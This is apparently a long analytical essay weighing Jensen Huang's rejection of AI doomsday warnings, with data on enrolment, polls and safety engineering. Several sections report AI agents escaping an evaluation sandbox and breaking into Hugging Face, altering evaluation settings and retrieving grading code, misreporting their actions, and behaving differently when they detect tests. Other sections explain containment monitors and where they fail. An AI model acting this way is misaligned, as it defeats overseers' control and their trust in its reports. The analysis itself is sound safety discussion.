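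Huang shares President Trump's view on AI regulation. AFP notes that Trump opposes strict rules, and Xinhua reports that he called Huang's reinstatement in November the "correct and proper decision". Huang risks very little by agreeing with the government, and Nvidia could lose a great deal if he fell out with it, but none of this shows that he tells the government what it wants to hear.

Huang's "0%" is therefore cheap talk in the economist's sense. He lost nothing by saying it, and a chip seller would want the public to believe it whether or not it was true. His advice that laboratories should not release models they can't control is more informative, because a laboratory that delays a product may buy fewer chips. But it is still only advice, and he would give up more if Nvidia refused to supply a laboratory that ignored it.

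### Huang's answer about his own interest

When CBS asked why the public should trust him, Huang did not deny having an interest. He argued that it gives him a reason to care about safety, because Nvidia would lose value if its products were unsafe.

There is much truth in this. A serious accident could frighten customers and lead to the restrictions Huang opposes. But Nvidia's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, while the public's possible losses have a far higher limit, if they have one at all.

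Suppose that faster development would raise Nvidia's value by 5%, but would also add a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out the company and does a hundred times as much damage to everyone else. On average, going faster would gain shareholders about 4% of the company's value and lose everyone else an amount equal to all of it (100 × 1%), before counting any benefits to them from faster AI. With these made-up numbers, a careful and honest chief executive who looked only at shareholders' interests would choose to go faster. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders a negative externality, and it is a common argument for regulation.

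Amodei could give the same answer as Huang. Anthropic also needs customers to trust its products, and its value would also fall after a disaster. If this is a reason to trust Huang's reassurance, it is also a reason to trust Amodei's warning, even though the two men disagree.

### What a motive can show

Motives matter more in this dispute than in most. Readers can check a mathematical proof without caring who paid for it, but Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Huang's "0%" are personal judgements, so the public has little to go on except how far it trusts each man. It is reasonable to trust someone less after learning that they would profit from being believed.

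There is a limit to how much a speaker's motives should lower our confidence in his claim. Suppose a woman puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, then reads Amodei's essay and, mainly on his authority, raises it to 5%. If she later decides that he would have written the essay whether or not he believed it, she should go back to 2%. She has no reason to go to zero, because a worthless piece of evidence for a claim is not evidence against it. Similarly, if she had lowered her estimate to 0.5% on Huang's authority and then noticed his shares, she should go back up to 2%.

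Smoke alarm makers profit when people worry about fires, and fires do kill people. Tobacco companies profited from telling smokers that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful, even though they were harmful. Both had an obvious financial motive, and researchers had to study fires and smoking to find out whether their claims were true.

Huang's argument on CBS therefore runs in the wrong order. A hidden motive can explain why people keep making a claim after someone has shown it to be baseless. Huang instead inferred the motive from his own inability to make sense of the claim, without evidence of what the motive was. His theory also doesn't easily explain why many researchers gave estimates as high as Hubinger's in the AI Impacts survey, even though they got no headlines for it.

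Huang's critics make the same mistake if they dismiss him because he sells chips. Owning shares does not affect the accuracy of his count of radiologists, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no chip business to protect, also object that nobody can measure a 10% chance of extinction.

Sincere people can also be wrong. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops unharvested because they expected Christ to return that October. Their sacrifice was strong evidence that they believed it, but they were mistaken. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he believes what he says, but they can't show that he has judged the danger correctly.

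Interests can also distort what people honestly believe. Huang spent 33 years building a company whose future depends on AI, so he may find it easy to believe that AI is safe. Researchers at a frontier laboratory may find it just as easy to believe that the fate of humanity depends on their work. Spence's test can't detect either error, because it only separates people who believe what they say from people who don't.

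## Whether the warnings do harm

A sincere, well-meant warning can still do damage. "Those predictions are hurtful," Huang told Klein in September, according to Scribner. He added that alarmists should not imagine they are "doing a social good". In the same interview, he called fears of existential threats a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

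Huang has said in interviews that alarm about AI scares young people away from college, reduces local support for data centres and holds back the use of AI in the United States. Doomsday warnings are not the only possible source of that alarm. Forecasts of mass unemployment also frighten people, as do reports of things AI has already done, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. When Huang complained in July that AI leaders were scaring Americans, he was talking mainly about unemployment forecasts, according to The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026).

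### Going to college

Huang argues that young people may not go to college because they expect AI to take the jobs they would be studying for. A person can have that fear about work without thinking about extinction.

Barshay (2026), in *Americans may have soured on college*, reports a Gallup poll from August 2026 in which 31% of Americans called a college education "very important", down from 70% in 2013. College enrolment has changed much less. In autumn 2025, 74% of students from low-poverty high schools went straight to college, compared with 73% a year earlier. The rate for high-poverty schools was 51% in both years. The national rate fell from 68% in 2014 to 63% in 2024, but most of that decline came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

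Preliminary figures for autumn 2026 do not show young people abandoning college either. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) gives these changes from a year earlier:

| Students at American colleges | Change in enrolment |
|---|---|
| All students | +0.2% |
| All undergraduates | +0.6% |
| Undergraduates aged 18 | −0.7% |
| Computing, four-year colleges | −12.4% |
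| Computing, two-year colleges | −12.3% |
| Computing, graduate level | −10.4% |
| Health, four-year colleges | +6.2% |
| Health, two-year colleges | +4.3% |
| Health, graduate level | +2.0% |

The small drop among 18-year-olds probably comes from a fall in births rather than from AI. American births peaked in 2007 and fell by about 1.6% the next year, so there were slightly fewer 18-year-olds to enrol. Most of these students had also made their plans before Coxon resigned in September, so the figures can't measure the effect of that month's warnings.

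### Choosing a career

The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that computing enrolment fell in autumn 2025, and fell by 8.4% at four-year colleges in spring 2026, while undergraduate enrolment as a whole grew by 1.3%.

Fear of AI is a plausible cause. In an April survey reported by Fortune (2026), about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study at one university, found that worry about automation discouraged students from going into software engineering and web development. They thought AI research was safer, so some were moving towards it.

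The growth in health degrees also suggests that students are planning for a different job market. Doomsday warnings would give them little reason to choose nursing over programming, since neither degree offers more protection against human extinction than the other.

Even the link with job forecasts is only a correlation. The Stanford economist Jacob Light, whom AlgeriaTech quotes, says the decline "could be related to AI" but has several possible causes, including the general job market. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* counted a record 32,266 bachelor's degrees in computer science, 48.5% more than five years earlier. New graduates would therefore face more competition even without AI. Students may also be reacting to actual hiring, since payroll records show employment falling among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. If so, students who chose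 another field because of a forecast may have benefited.

Radiology is a better case for Huang, because Hinton's prediction was specific and wrong, and anyone who followed his advice missed a well-paid career. AuntMinnie's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* describes a survey in which 70 medical students ranked radiology first. When the students ranked the specialties again as if AI would have no effect, 84 put radiology first. By that measure, AI had put off 14 students, or one in six of those who would otherwise have chosen radiology first. Among students who had radiology in their top three, 29% expected AI to replace radiologists, but 68% thought it would reduce the demand for them.

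*Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a survey of 281 students, found a weaker effect. About 10% said the impact of AI would change their choice of specialty, 34% said perhaps and 57% said no. Three quarters of them had not wanted to be radiologists in the first place.

Students may not act on what they say in a survey. Applications for American training posts in diagnostic radiology rose by 39% between the 2014–15 and 2017–18 cycles, a period that includes Hinton's remark. They might have risen further without it, and because hospitals are short of radiologists, losing even a few good candidates would do harm. The surveys are still the best evidence that a confident prediction about AI can hurt people who believe it. But Hinton's prediction was about jobs and came with career advice, unlike most warnings of extinction.

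### Opposition to data centres

Dina reports that Huang told Klein alarmism is hurting the industry, including by weakening local support for data centres. In Lichtenberg (2026), *‘Shouldn’t be allowed to talk in public’*, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chipmaker Cerebras, explained how that might happen. He said people who keep hearing that AI will kill all jobs and might destroy humanity can point at a data centre but not at AI itself.

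This is plausible, but Feldman offered no measurements, and he also gave a competing explanation, that the first builders were bad at working with towns. He described a project in a small Texas town where he asked the builder to build a football field for the high school and pay the school's power bill for ten years. An offer like that makes sense if residents are weighing local benefits and drawbacks, but it would do little to persuade people who thought the building might help end the world.

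Huang has also blamed the industry. In a CNBC interview on 26 August, he said it needed to do better on data centres, especially in talking with the people who live near them. Nvidia's head of sustainability instead blamed fear of the unknown for the opposition to data centres, according to Semafor's *‘Fear of the unknown’ drives data center pushback, Nvidia exec says* (2026).

Lee (2026), in *'Don't panic about Kimi K3'*, was already describing growing opposition across the United States in July, so the September warnings cannot have been the original cause. Earlier doomsday warnings could have contributed, but so could electricity prices, noise, water use and distrust of large technology companies.

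Polls show that several of these worries are common. In August 2025 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and that 61% were concerned about the electricity it uses. In a YouGov poll from the same summer, a little over 40% were concerned about AI ending the human race. The questions differed, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, and both polls predate the disputes of 2026. The polls don't show which worry leads someone to attend a planning meeting, since many people have all three. To find out, researchers would have to ask opponents of particular projects for their reasons, or compare similar towns where people had heard different things about AI.

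### Whether fear slows the use of AI

In July, Huang said the United States risked losing its competitive edge by failing to adopt AI, The News International reports. Doomsday warnings would be responsible for such a loss only if they made people or companies use less AI than they otherwise would.

Total demand shows little sign of this. Feldman said that customers want more computing for running AI models than any chipmaker can deliver, and that the main constraint is unfinished data centres. He blamed the delays on shortages of turbines, switches and electricians. Feldman sells AI chips, so he has an interest in describing demand as strong, but his company also reported in a filing that it is behind on the capacity it owes OpenAI.

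High total demand could still hide hesitation among particular groups, such as schools or small firms. Fear could also slow adoption indirectly if it stopped towns from approving data centres. A delay is only harmful if the AI would have been useful. A hospital may be right to wait for better evidence before buying a diagnostic program.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harm

Researchers have tested only one of Huang's claims, the one about distraction, in large experiments on doomsday warnings themselves. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

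One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's possible effects. If warnings about extinction distract people from immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, the first group should have rated those harms as less serious than the control group did.

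The results below are differences between the group that read about extinction and the control group. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
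| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
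| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, in the first experiment, about immediate harm as well. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment suggests that they distract people from immediate harm. That result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The third experiment's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so the general effect is unlikely to be a drop as large as 0.42. The correction for multiple tests matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all of them were false, about three would still pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance.

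Participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This was true even of those who had just read about the end of humanity.

These experiments measured people's opinions after they had read a few headlines once. They can't show how years of such headlines affect people or the attention of governments. A person can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time to discuss them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

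In some versions of the argument, talk of extinction does harm by feeding hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. In that case, investment and warnings would rise together even though the warnings had not caused the boom.

Huang may have had another kind of distraction in mind, that warnings divert effort from safety work. Hong reports that Huang told CBS "scaring people is unnecessary" and that companies should put their engineering resources into safety and verification. But warnings take little time away from that work. Writing an alarming post takes an afternoon, and Hubinger wrote his while leading Anthropic's work on alignment.

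### When a warning is worth its costs

*Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial that had called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. It argues that even a small chance of a very large loss from AI deserves attention. People hold fire drills for the same reason, even though the drills interrupt work.

The earlier test for precautions needs only a small change to work for warnings. With p and L again standing for the chance of catastrophe and the loss from it, let r be the share of that chance that a warning removes by prompting precautions. Let D be everything the warning costs, including discouraged students, delayed projects and the precautions themselves. The warning is worth giving if

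p × r × L > D.

If p is 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure, and the warnings remove a hundredth of that risk, they would save about 300,000 lives on average in a population of eight billion (0.0038 × 0.01 × 8 billion). That would outweigh a good deal of disruption on campuses.

However, L is so large that this multiplication could justify almost any warning, so the argument depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured. r would be zero if the warnings changed nothing, or if safety staff could have obtained the same precautions by talking privately to their managers. It would be negative if the warnings convinced investors that AI was powerful enough to be worth racing to build, or if repeated false alarms led people to ignore a later warning that was correct.

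There is little evidence on whether warnings change what AI companies and their leaders do. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations in the summer of 2026 because of actual break-outs, not warnings. Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, but he may have started writing it before then.

Warnings of extinction may have little effect on the general public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that harms in everyday life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they were looking for messages that would move people. If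 they are right, doomsday warnings frighten the public less than Huang fears, but also do less to make people demand precautions. The warnings could still be worth giving if they persuaded the executives and officials who decide how AI is built.

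## Whether AI safety is an ordinary engineering problem

Huang's alternative to frightening people is for laboratories to study real accidents as engineers do, tracing each one to its root cause and then changing their procedures, as he told the All-In Summit, according to 虎嗅网. He doesn't expect this to slow AI down. In 董静's (2026) Chinese transcript of the Klein interview, published in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火*, he says that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, and that safety, alignment and evaluation are part of AI's progress.

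### Software with an objective

Huang described an agent to Klein as software that has an objective, makes a plan and works towards the objective. 冷眸 writes that Huang was wary of the word "relentless", because persistence takes willpower and AI has only electrical power. Huang pointed out that programmers have talked for decades about spawning and killing processes without thinking that the processes were like people.

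Huang is right that the vocabulary proves nothing, and this weakens any warning that assumes AI will crave power as a dictator does. But the argument shared by Coxon, Hubinger and the MIRI writers requires only software that pursues an objective very effectively. Such software doesn't need a will, just as a guided missile has none but is still hard to evade.

Huang treats containment, which means keeping an agent inside its sandbox, as a separate job from alignment. Dina reports that he described alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which is making a system pursue what people intend. A list of banned methods covers only the methods that somebody thought of. For example, a hospital that tells an agent to raise its patient satisfaction score can forbid it to edit survey answers, but may not think to forbid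 sending the survey only to patients who recovered quickly.

Working on both alignment and sandboxing makes sense because each is a backup for the other. A good sandbox leaves a badly aligned agent able to do little harm, and a well-aligned agent has no reason to break out of a bad sandbox. If each safeguard failed once in 100 runs, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail once in 10,000 runs. In practice the failures are related, since an agent with the wrong goal is most likely to push against its sandbox, so the true figure could be much closer to one in 100.

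### The break-in at Hugging Face

Klein spent much of the interview on a case in which both safeguards failed. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

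About 58% of the agents (700 of 1,200) joined. If each had an independent 1% chance of going astray, only about a dozen would have. So their failures must have shared a cause, such as similar training, the same task or ideas that spread on the message board. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is a reason for caution about using one AI model to monitor another, because a monitor built from a similar model may share the fault it is meant to catch.

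Huang told Klein that the break-in exposed an engineering problem. Containment had failed, he said, and testers must make sure the software they test is confined. He said alignment had failed too. Agents work towards whatever earns their reward, and if developers define the target incompletely, an agent will look for the most direct route to it. He saw nothing mysterious in agents working together, since computers have run cooperating processes for decades.

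METR's finding about the scoring fits this diagnosis well, but it also fits the warnings' premise that training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend. The two sides largely agree about what went wrong in July but disagree about whether fixes will keep up as systems become more capable.

The comparison with cooperating processes is weaker. Programmers who write software that runs on many computers decide how its parts exchange messages, but nobody at OpenAI had decided that the agents should have a message board.

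Klein asked what should happen if the laboratories don't know how to align their systems, and Huang said they should not release them. Klein pointed out that OpenAI had not released this one. Huang replied that the laboratory should find the root cause, research a solution and improve its process. As long as a laboratory knows what the problem is, he said, it has an engineering problem. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) quotes him contrasting this with a laboratory that says "there is no way to contain our experiments". He said such laboratories would have to close.

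That answer makes his position less absolute than the phrase "engineering problem" suggests. He accepts that a laboratory could build something it cannot contain, and that the harm to humanity would then be too great. He is confident because he believes laboratories have not reached that point and can tell when they are approaching it.

### What OpenShell and Sentry do

On 28 September, Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, its own fix for containment. In a post for developers, *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*, Nvidia (2026) explains the design by comparing agents with web pages. In the 1990s, a page could run harmful code on a visitor's computer. Browsers became much safer when they began treating the code as untrusted and running each page in its own sandbox. Nvidia argues that this security let the web grow faster, and hopes for the same with agents.

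The post attributes the recent break-outs to a combination of tools, time, "ambiguous instructions" and a wish for agents to think creatively, rather than to any single new ability. It also mentions some agents misreported what they had done.

OpenShell, the software half of the platform, limits which files, tools, networks and credentials an agent can use. It enforces these limits through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which other programs depend on to open a file or a network connection. An agent that books business trips might get access to a calendar and an airline's website but not to the payroll. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said that developers can formally verify that an agent has "enough authority to do its job and no more", according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

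Sentry monitors the agent from separate hardware, a BlueField-4 processor of the kind that handles a computer's network traffic. The separation matters because an agent that took over its own computer could switch off a monitor running there. Sentry records the agent's interactions, the tools it uses and OpenShell's decisions about it. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, the processor also sits on the only path between the agent's computer and the AI model. The agent needs the model to choose its next step, so cutting that path stops it from continuing.

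OpenShell is designed to block an AI agent's attempts to exceed its permissions, and Sentry can quarantine the agent. Bomey (2026) reported Nvidia's promised reaction time in the headline *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*. That is far faster than a person watching a screen could react, but it excludes the time the system takes to recognise that something is wrong. Harm made up of permitted actions is much harder to recognise than an attempt to reach a forbidden network address, which is easy to detect. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and edit a public website could publish the records without exceeding either permission.

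At the launch, Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called the platform a "step in the right direction". But he said that traditional security could not yet solve several problems, such as "what is a good security policy to configure the system with?" (Chan and D'Innocenzio, 2026, in a longer version of the Associated Press report). Software can check that an agent obeys its policy, but somebody still has to choose a good policy.

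Nvidia also proposes giving agents more authority when people can see more of their reasoning. This is sensible if the visible reasoning is honest and complete. Some agents misreported their actions, which is a reason to check their reasoning against Sentry's records.

Boitano said that, "from what we know", the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if laboratories had used it early on to evaluate models. The claim is plausible, because agents in a sandbox with no working route to the outside could not have reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents, so the claim depends on whether Nvidia's barrier would have contained them when OpenAI's did not.

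Nobody appears to have published an independent test of this. More than 100 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were using the platform at its launch, but that is evidence of demand rather than security. An outside team could test it convincingly by putting agents as capable as OpenAI's behind the platform, giving them a similar task and counting how many reached a decoy.

### Eighty per cent on verification

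Huang wants laboratories to change how they divide their effort as well as what they buy. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 20% of its work into design and 80% into verification, or checking that a design does what it should. He said most AI laboratories put 80% into making models more capable. He expects the balance to reverse, and said the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. 冷眸 reports that he explained the present balance by saying the laboratories spent more than a decade trying to make AI useful at all and are only now becoming companies that engineer products.

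A laboratory could reverse the balance in two very different ways. The table starts from a budget of 100 units and applies Huang's shares to it, although he was describing shares of effort and tenfold growth in computing power.

| Case | Capability | Evaluation | Evaluation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, by Huang's estimate | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Evaluation grows tenfold, capability unchanged | 80 | 200 | 71% |
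| Balance flips within the same budget | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Balance flips, capability unchanged | 80 | 320 | 80% |

With a fixed budget, the laboratory would have to cut its work on capability by three quarters. This would slow AI down considerably, even if Huang described it differently. To keep its work on capability unchanged, the laboratory would have to increase evaluation sixteenfold, and Nvidia would profit from selling it the chips. Huang's tenfold growth suggests that he means something closer to the second option.

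The percentages are rough figures from an interview, and Nvidia's 80% does not measure spending on safety. Chip companies do so much verification because mistakes are expensive. In 1994 customers found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes got divisions wrong, because five entries were missing from a table inside the chip. Intel could not fix the chips with a software update, and it set aside $475 million, largely to replace them.

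An AI laboratory can often correct a flawed model within days, so it has had less reason to check everything beforehand. Relying on later fixes is reasonable when a chatbot gets dates wrong, but not when a model could do irreversible damage. For such models, Huang's comparison with chips is a strong argument for spending more on evaluation.

### An adder and an agent

More checking helps most when the checkers know the right answer. Chip engineers work from a written specification that defines it. For an adder, one of the simplest parts of a chip, the right answer is the sum of its inputs.

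An adder takes two whole numbers and produces their sum. If each number has 64 binary digits, there are 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take around 10^22 years. Engineers don't need to, because they can prove that the adder is right. It works in columns, as a child does on paper. Each column takes one digit from each number, a and b, and a carry c from the column before. It produces a digit s of the answer and a carry d for the next column. The column is correct if

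a + b + c = 2d + s.

Since a, b and c can each be only 0 or 1, there are eight cases to check. Now multiply each column's equation by its place value (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and add up all 64 equations. Every carry passed from one column to the next appears once on each side and cancels out. With no carry into the first column, what remains is

A + B = S + 2^64 × (final carry),

where A and B are the two numbers and S is the 64-digit answer. This is exactly what the specification requires, so eight small checks and a little algebra have covered every possible input.

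A whole processor is far more complicated, and engineers rely on simulations to check much of it, which is how faults like the Pentium's get through. But once someone noticed the Pentium's wrong answers, nobody could reasonably dispute the fault, because anyone could do the division by hand.

Suppose a company tells an agent to free up space on its servers without causing harm, and the agent deletes ten years of old emails. The storage manager is pleased, but the company's lawyer needs some of those emails for a court case. Nobody had defined harm, and whether the deletion was harmful depends on a court case that the agent may have known nothing about. Testers also have no complete list of situations to test, and they can't check each step separately, as they could with the adder's columns, because a series of harmless steps can end in harm.

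Evaluators therefore have to give an agent a sample of tasks and count the failures. By the same 3/n rule of thumb that applies to years without a catastrophe, 10,000 tests without a failure would show that the agent causes harm in fewer than 0.03% of tasks. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, it could still cause harm almost 300 times a day. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble the real work.

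Huang could fairly reply that engineers make many things safe without a complete specification. Drug companies test medicines even though nobody has a specification for the human body. Airlines became very safe partly because manufacturers fixed the problems that investigators found after each crash, which is the method Huang recommends. That method works well as long as people survive the accidents and learn from them, but it can't help with the kind of accident the doomsday warnings are about, which would leave no one to investigate.

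Engineers can also specify part of the problem exactly. A developer can prove that a sandbox enforces the rule "never open this file", whereas "never cause harm" has no precise meaning for a computer. The chip analogy is therefore quite good for containment, at least when the policy is simple, but poor for alignment, where the hard part is specifying the correct behaviour.

### When a model recognises the test

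Unlike an adder circuit, which gives the same answer on a test bench as in a laptop, an AI model may behave differently when tested, because it can often detect the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of the cases it tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the model voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

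Huang could cite a result from the same article. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That drop of more than 90% looks like successful engineering, but the newer model also suspects more often that it is being tested, so part of the drop could come from it behaving better when it thinks it is being watched. The two figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

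The 96% also needs careful interpretation, partly because a suspicious model may behave no differently. If a model were also suspicious during 96% of its ordinary work, its suspicion would not help it tell tests from real use. The concern depends on how much the rate of suspicion differs between tests and real use, and on any difference in behaviour.

Engineers have faced this problem before. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI evaluators can do something similar by building tests from records of real work, or by monitoring agents after release and comparing their behaviour with the test results.

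Evaluators can also look inside the model. *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns associated with recognising a test, suppressed them and ran the tests again. Some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. This confirms that awareness of a test can make a model's results look better, but it also gives evaluators a way to estimate by how much.

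These methods reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. A researcher can drive a suspect car around town at little risk to anyone, but nobody can responsibly give an AI system real control of a power grid to see whether it abuses that control. Tests for the most dangerous behaviour will therefore have to remain artificial.

### Self-improvement inside the laboratory

Huang relies most heavily on testing when he talks about recursive self-improvement, which he told Klein is how computing has always worked. Engineers use software to design computers, which then run the software that helps design the next ones. An agent, he said, can do a task, review how it went, look for a more efficient method and save that method as a skill. Developers can later use those skills and memories to train the next model. He agreed that this cycle is happening and getting faster.

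At the All-In Summit he named some of the techniques, according to 龙. One is low-rank adaptation, which improves a model without retraining all of it. A large model consists mostly of big tables of numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. Instead of changing them all, developers leave the table W alone and add the product of two thin tables:

new table = W + B × A.

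If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the developers have to train only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the number in the original matrix. They can also remove the addition and compare the model's behaviour with and without it. This kind of improvement looks much more like a software update than a runaway process.

Over time, Huang said, a company can retrain the underlying model on what it has learned. The tests he requires before each release include checks for regressions, which are things the old version did properly and the new one gets wrong. These checks are valuable and can reveal, for example, that a new model has become worse at refusing dangerous requests, but they can't reveal that it has gained an ability nobody thought to test for. According to 董静, Huang also said that Nvidia would not provide computing power to systems whose evaluation left people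 out. How much that protects anyone depends on whether people can keep up with the pace of development. Two months of checks is a modest delay when each generation takes a year to build. If the next generation took a week, a laboratory would spend most of its time waiting and would be tempted to start using the new model internally before the checks were complete.

Testing a system before release does not address that internal use. The agents in the July break-in were still being tested, so the accident happened during the evaluation that was meant to make the system safe. They reached OpenAI's own systems as well as outside companies. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Huang's argument about self-improvement depends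 on evaluation, and an agent that can change how its makers evaluate it could make that step unreliable.

Huang has an answer to this, since he told Klein that a system must stay isolated until it is ready to deal with the outside world. Hong reports that Nvidia designed its platform to control agents at every stage from testing to deployment. Laboratories could go further by treating internal use as a kind of release and requiring a model to pass tests before it can access the company's code or training systems. Biologists already handle dangerous microbes this way, with precautions that depend on the danger and apply from the first experiment, long before there is a product to sell.

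An AI laboratory has to choose the strength of the sandbox before it can test how capable a new model is, whereas biologists usually know roughly what they are handling. The usual engineering solution is to test the model at intervals during training and strengthen the sandbox as the model improves. That works if the model's gains between tests are small compared with the margin of safety. If one round of self-improvement brought a much larger jump than the rounds before it, the laboratory would find out when the new model was already running in a sandbox built for a weaker one.

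## Who should slow AI down

Huang accepts that some laboratories may need to develop their next model more slowly if their models are becoming too capable for their sandboxes to contain. He objects to governments making that decision for them in advance, which is most likely what "Don't try to stifle AI" means as policy advice.

### Actual and hypothetical harm

Huang urged the G20's trade and commerce ministers in North Carolina to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm, and said companies should "take it upon themselves to develop the technology safely", as Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders to Hop on Trump's Anti-Regulation* reports. He told the ministers that the worst outcome for a country would be to miss the benefits of AI and fall behind, and that fearful talk could cause this. In July he had asked policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialised,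 according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) summarises his position as preferring existing laws to new ones.

There is a good case for waiting, because a government that writes rules before any harm occurs has to guess what the harm will look like, and a rule based on a bad guess can be hard to undo. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction far more seriously than Huang does, makes a similar argument in Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. He opposes laws about how companies may train models, because governments are slow to repeal bad requirements and developers may get around a ban on one technique by using a worse one.

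The line between actual and hypothetical harm is blurry because the same rule can address both. A rule requiring stronger containment would address actual harms like the break-in at Hugging Face as well as the hypothetical harm of human extinction. Huang's approach would allow such a rule now. His approach fails if the first serious loss of control is irreversible, because governments would have had no smaller one to learn from.

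The history of cars, Huang's example of a technology that grew safer as it advanced, partly supports him. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, American roads had about 24 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921, 5.5 in 1966 and 1.3 in 2023. The first fall, of about three quarters, supports Huang because it came before federal safety standards for cars, which followed from a law Congress passed in 1966. The second fall, about as large, came while carmakers had to fit seat belts and certify that new models met the standards before selling them. Better roads, medicine and policing also helped, so the totals do not show how much the standards contributed.

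Congress also acted only after decades of deaths, which fits Huang's advice to wait for actual harm. But as with air crashes, most people survived and could learn from those deaths.

Huang argued at the same G20 meeting that every country needs AI because it is infrastructure, "just as it's water, roads, electricity, the internet", according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*. The comparison with water fits poorly with his opposition to rules on hypothetical harms, since governments test drinking water without waiting for people to fall ill.

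### When Huang would slow down

Huang's remarks over the summer and autumn contain several conditions for stopping or slowing.

| What should happen | When | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or pace the work | The company feels out of control | The laboratory |
| Hold back the product | It is not ready | The laboratory |
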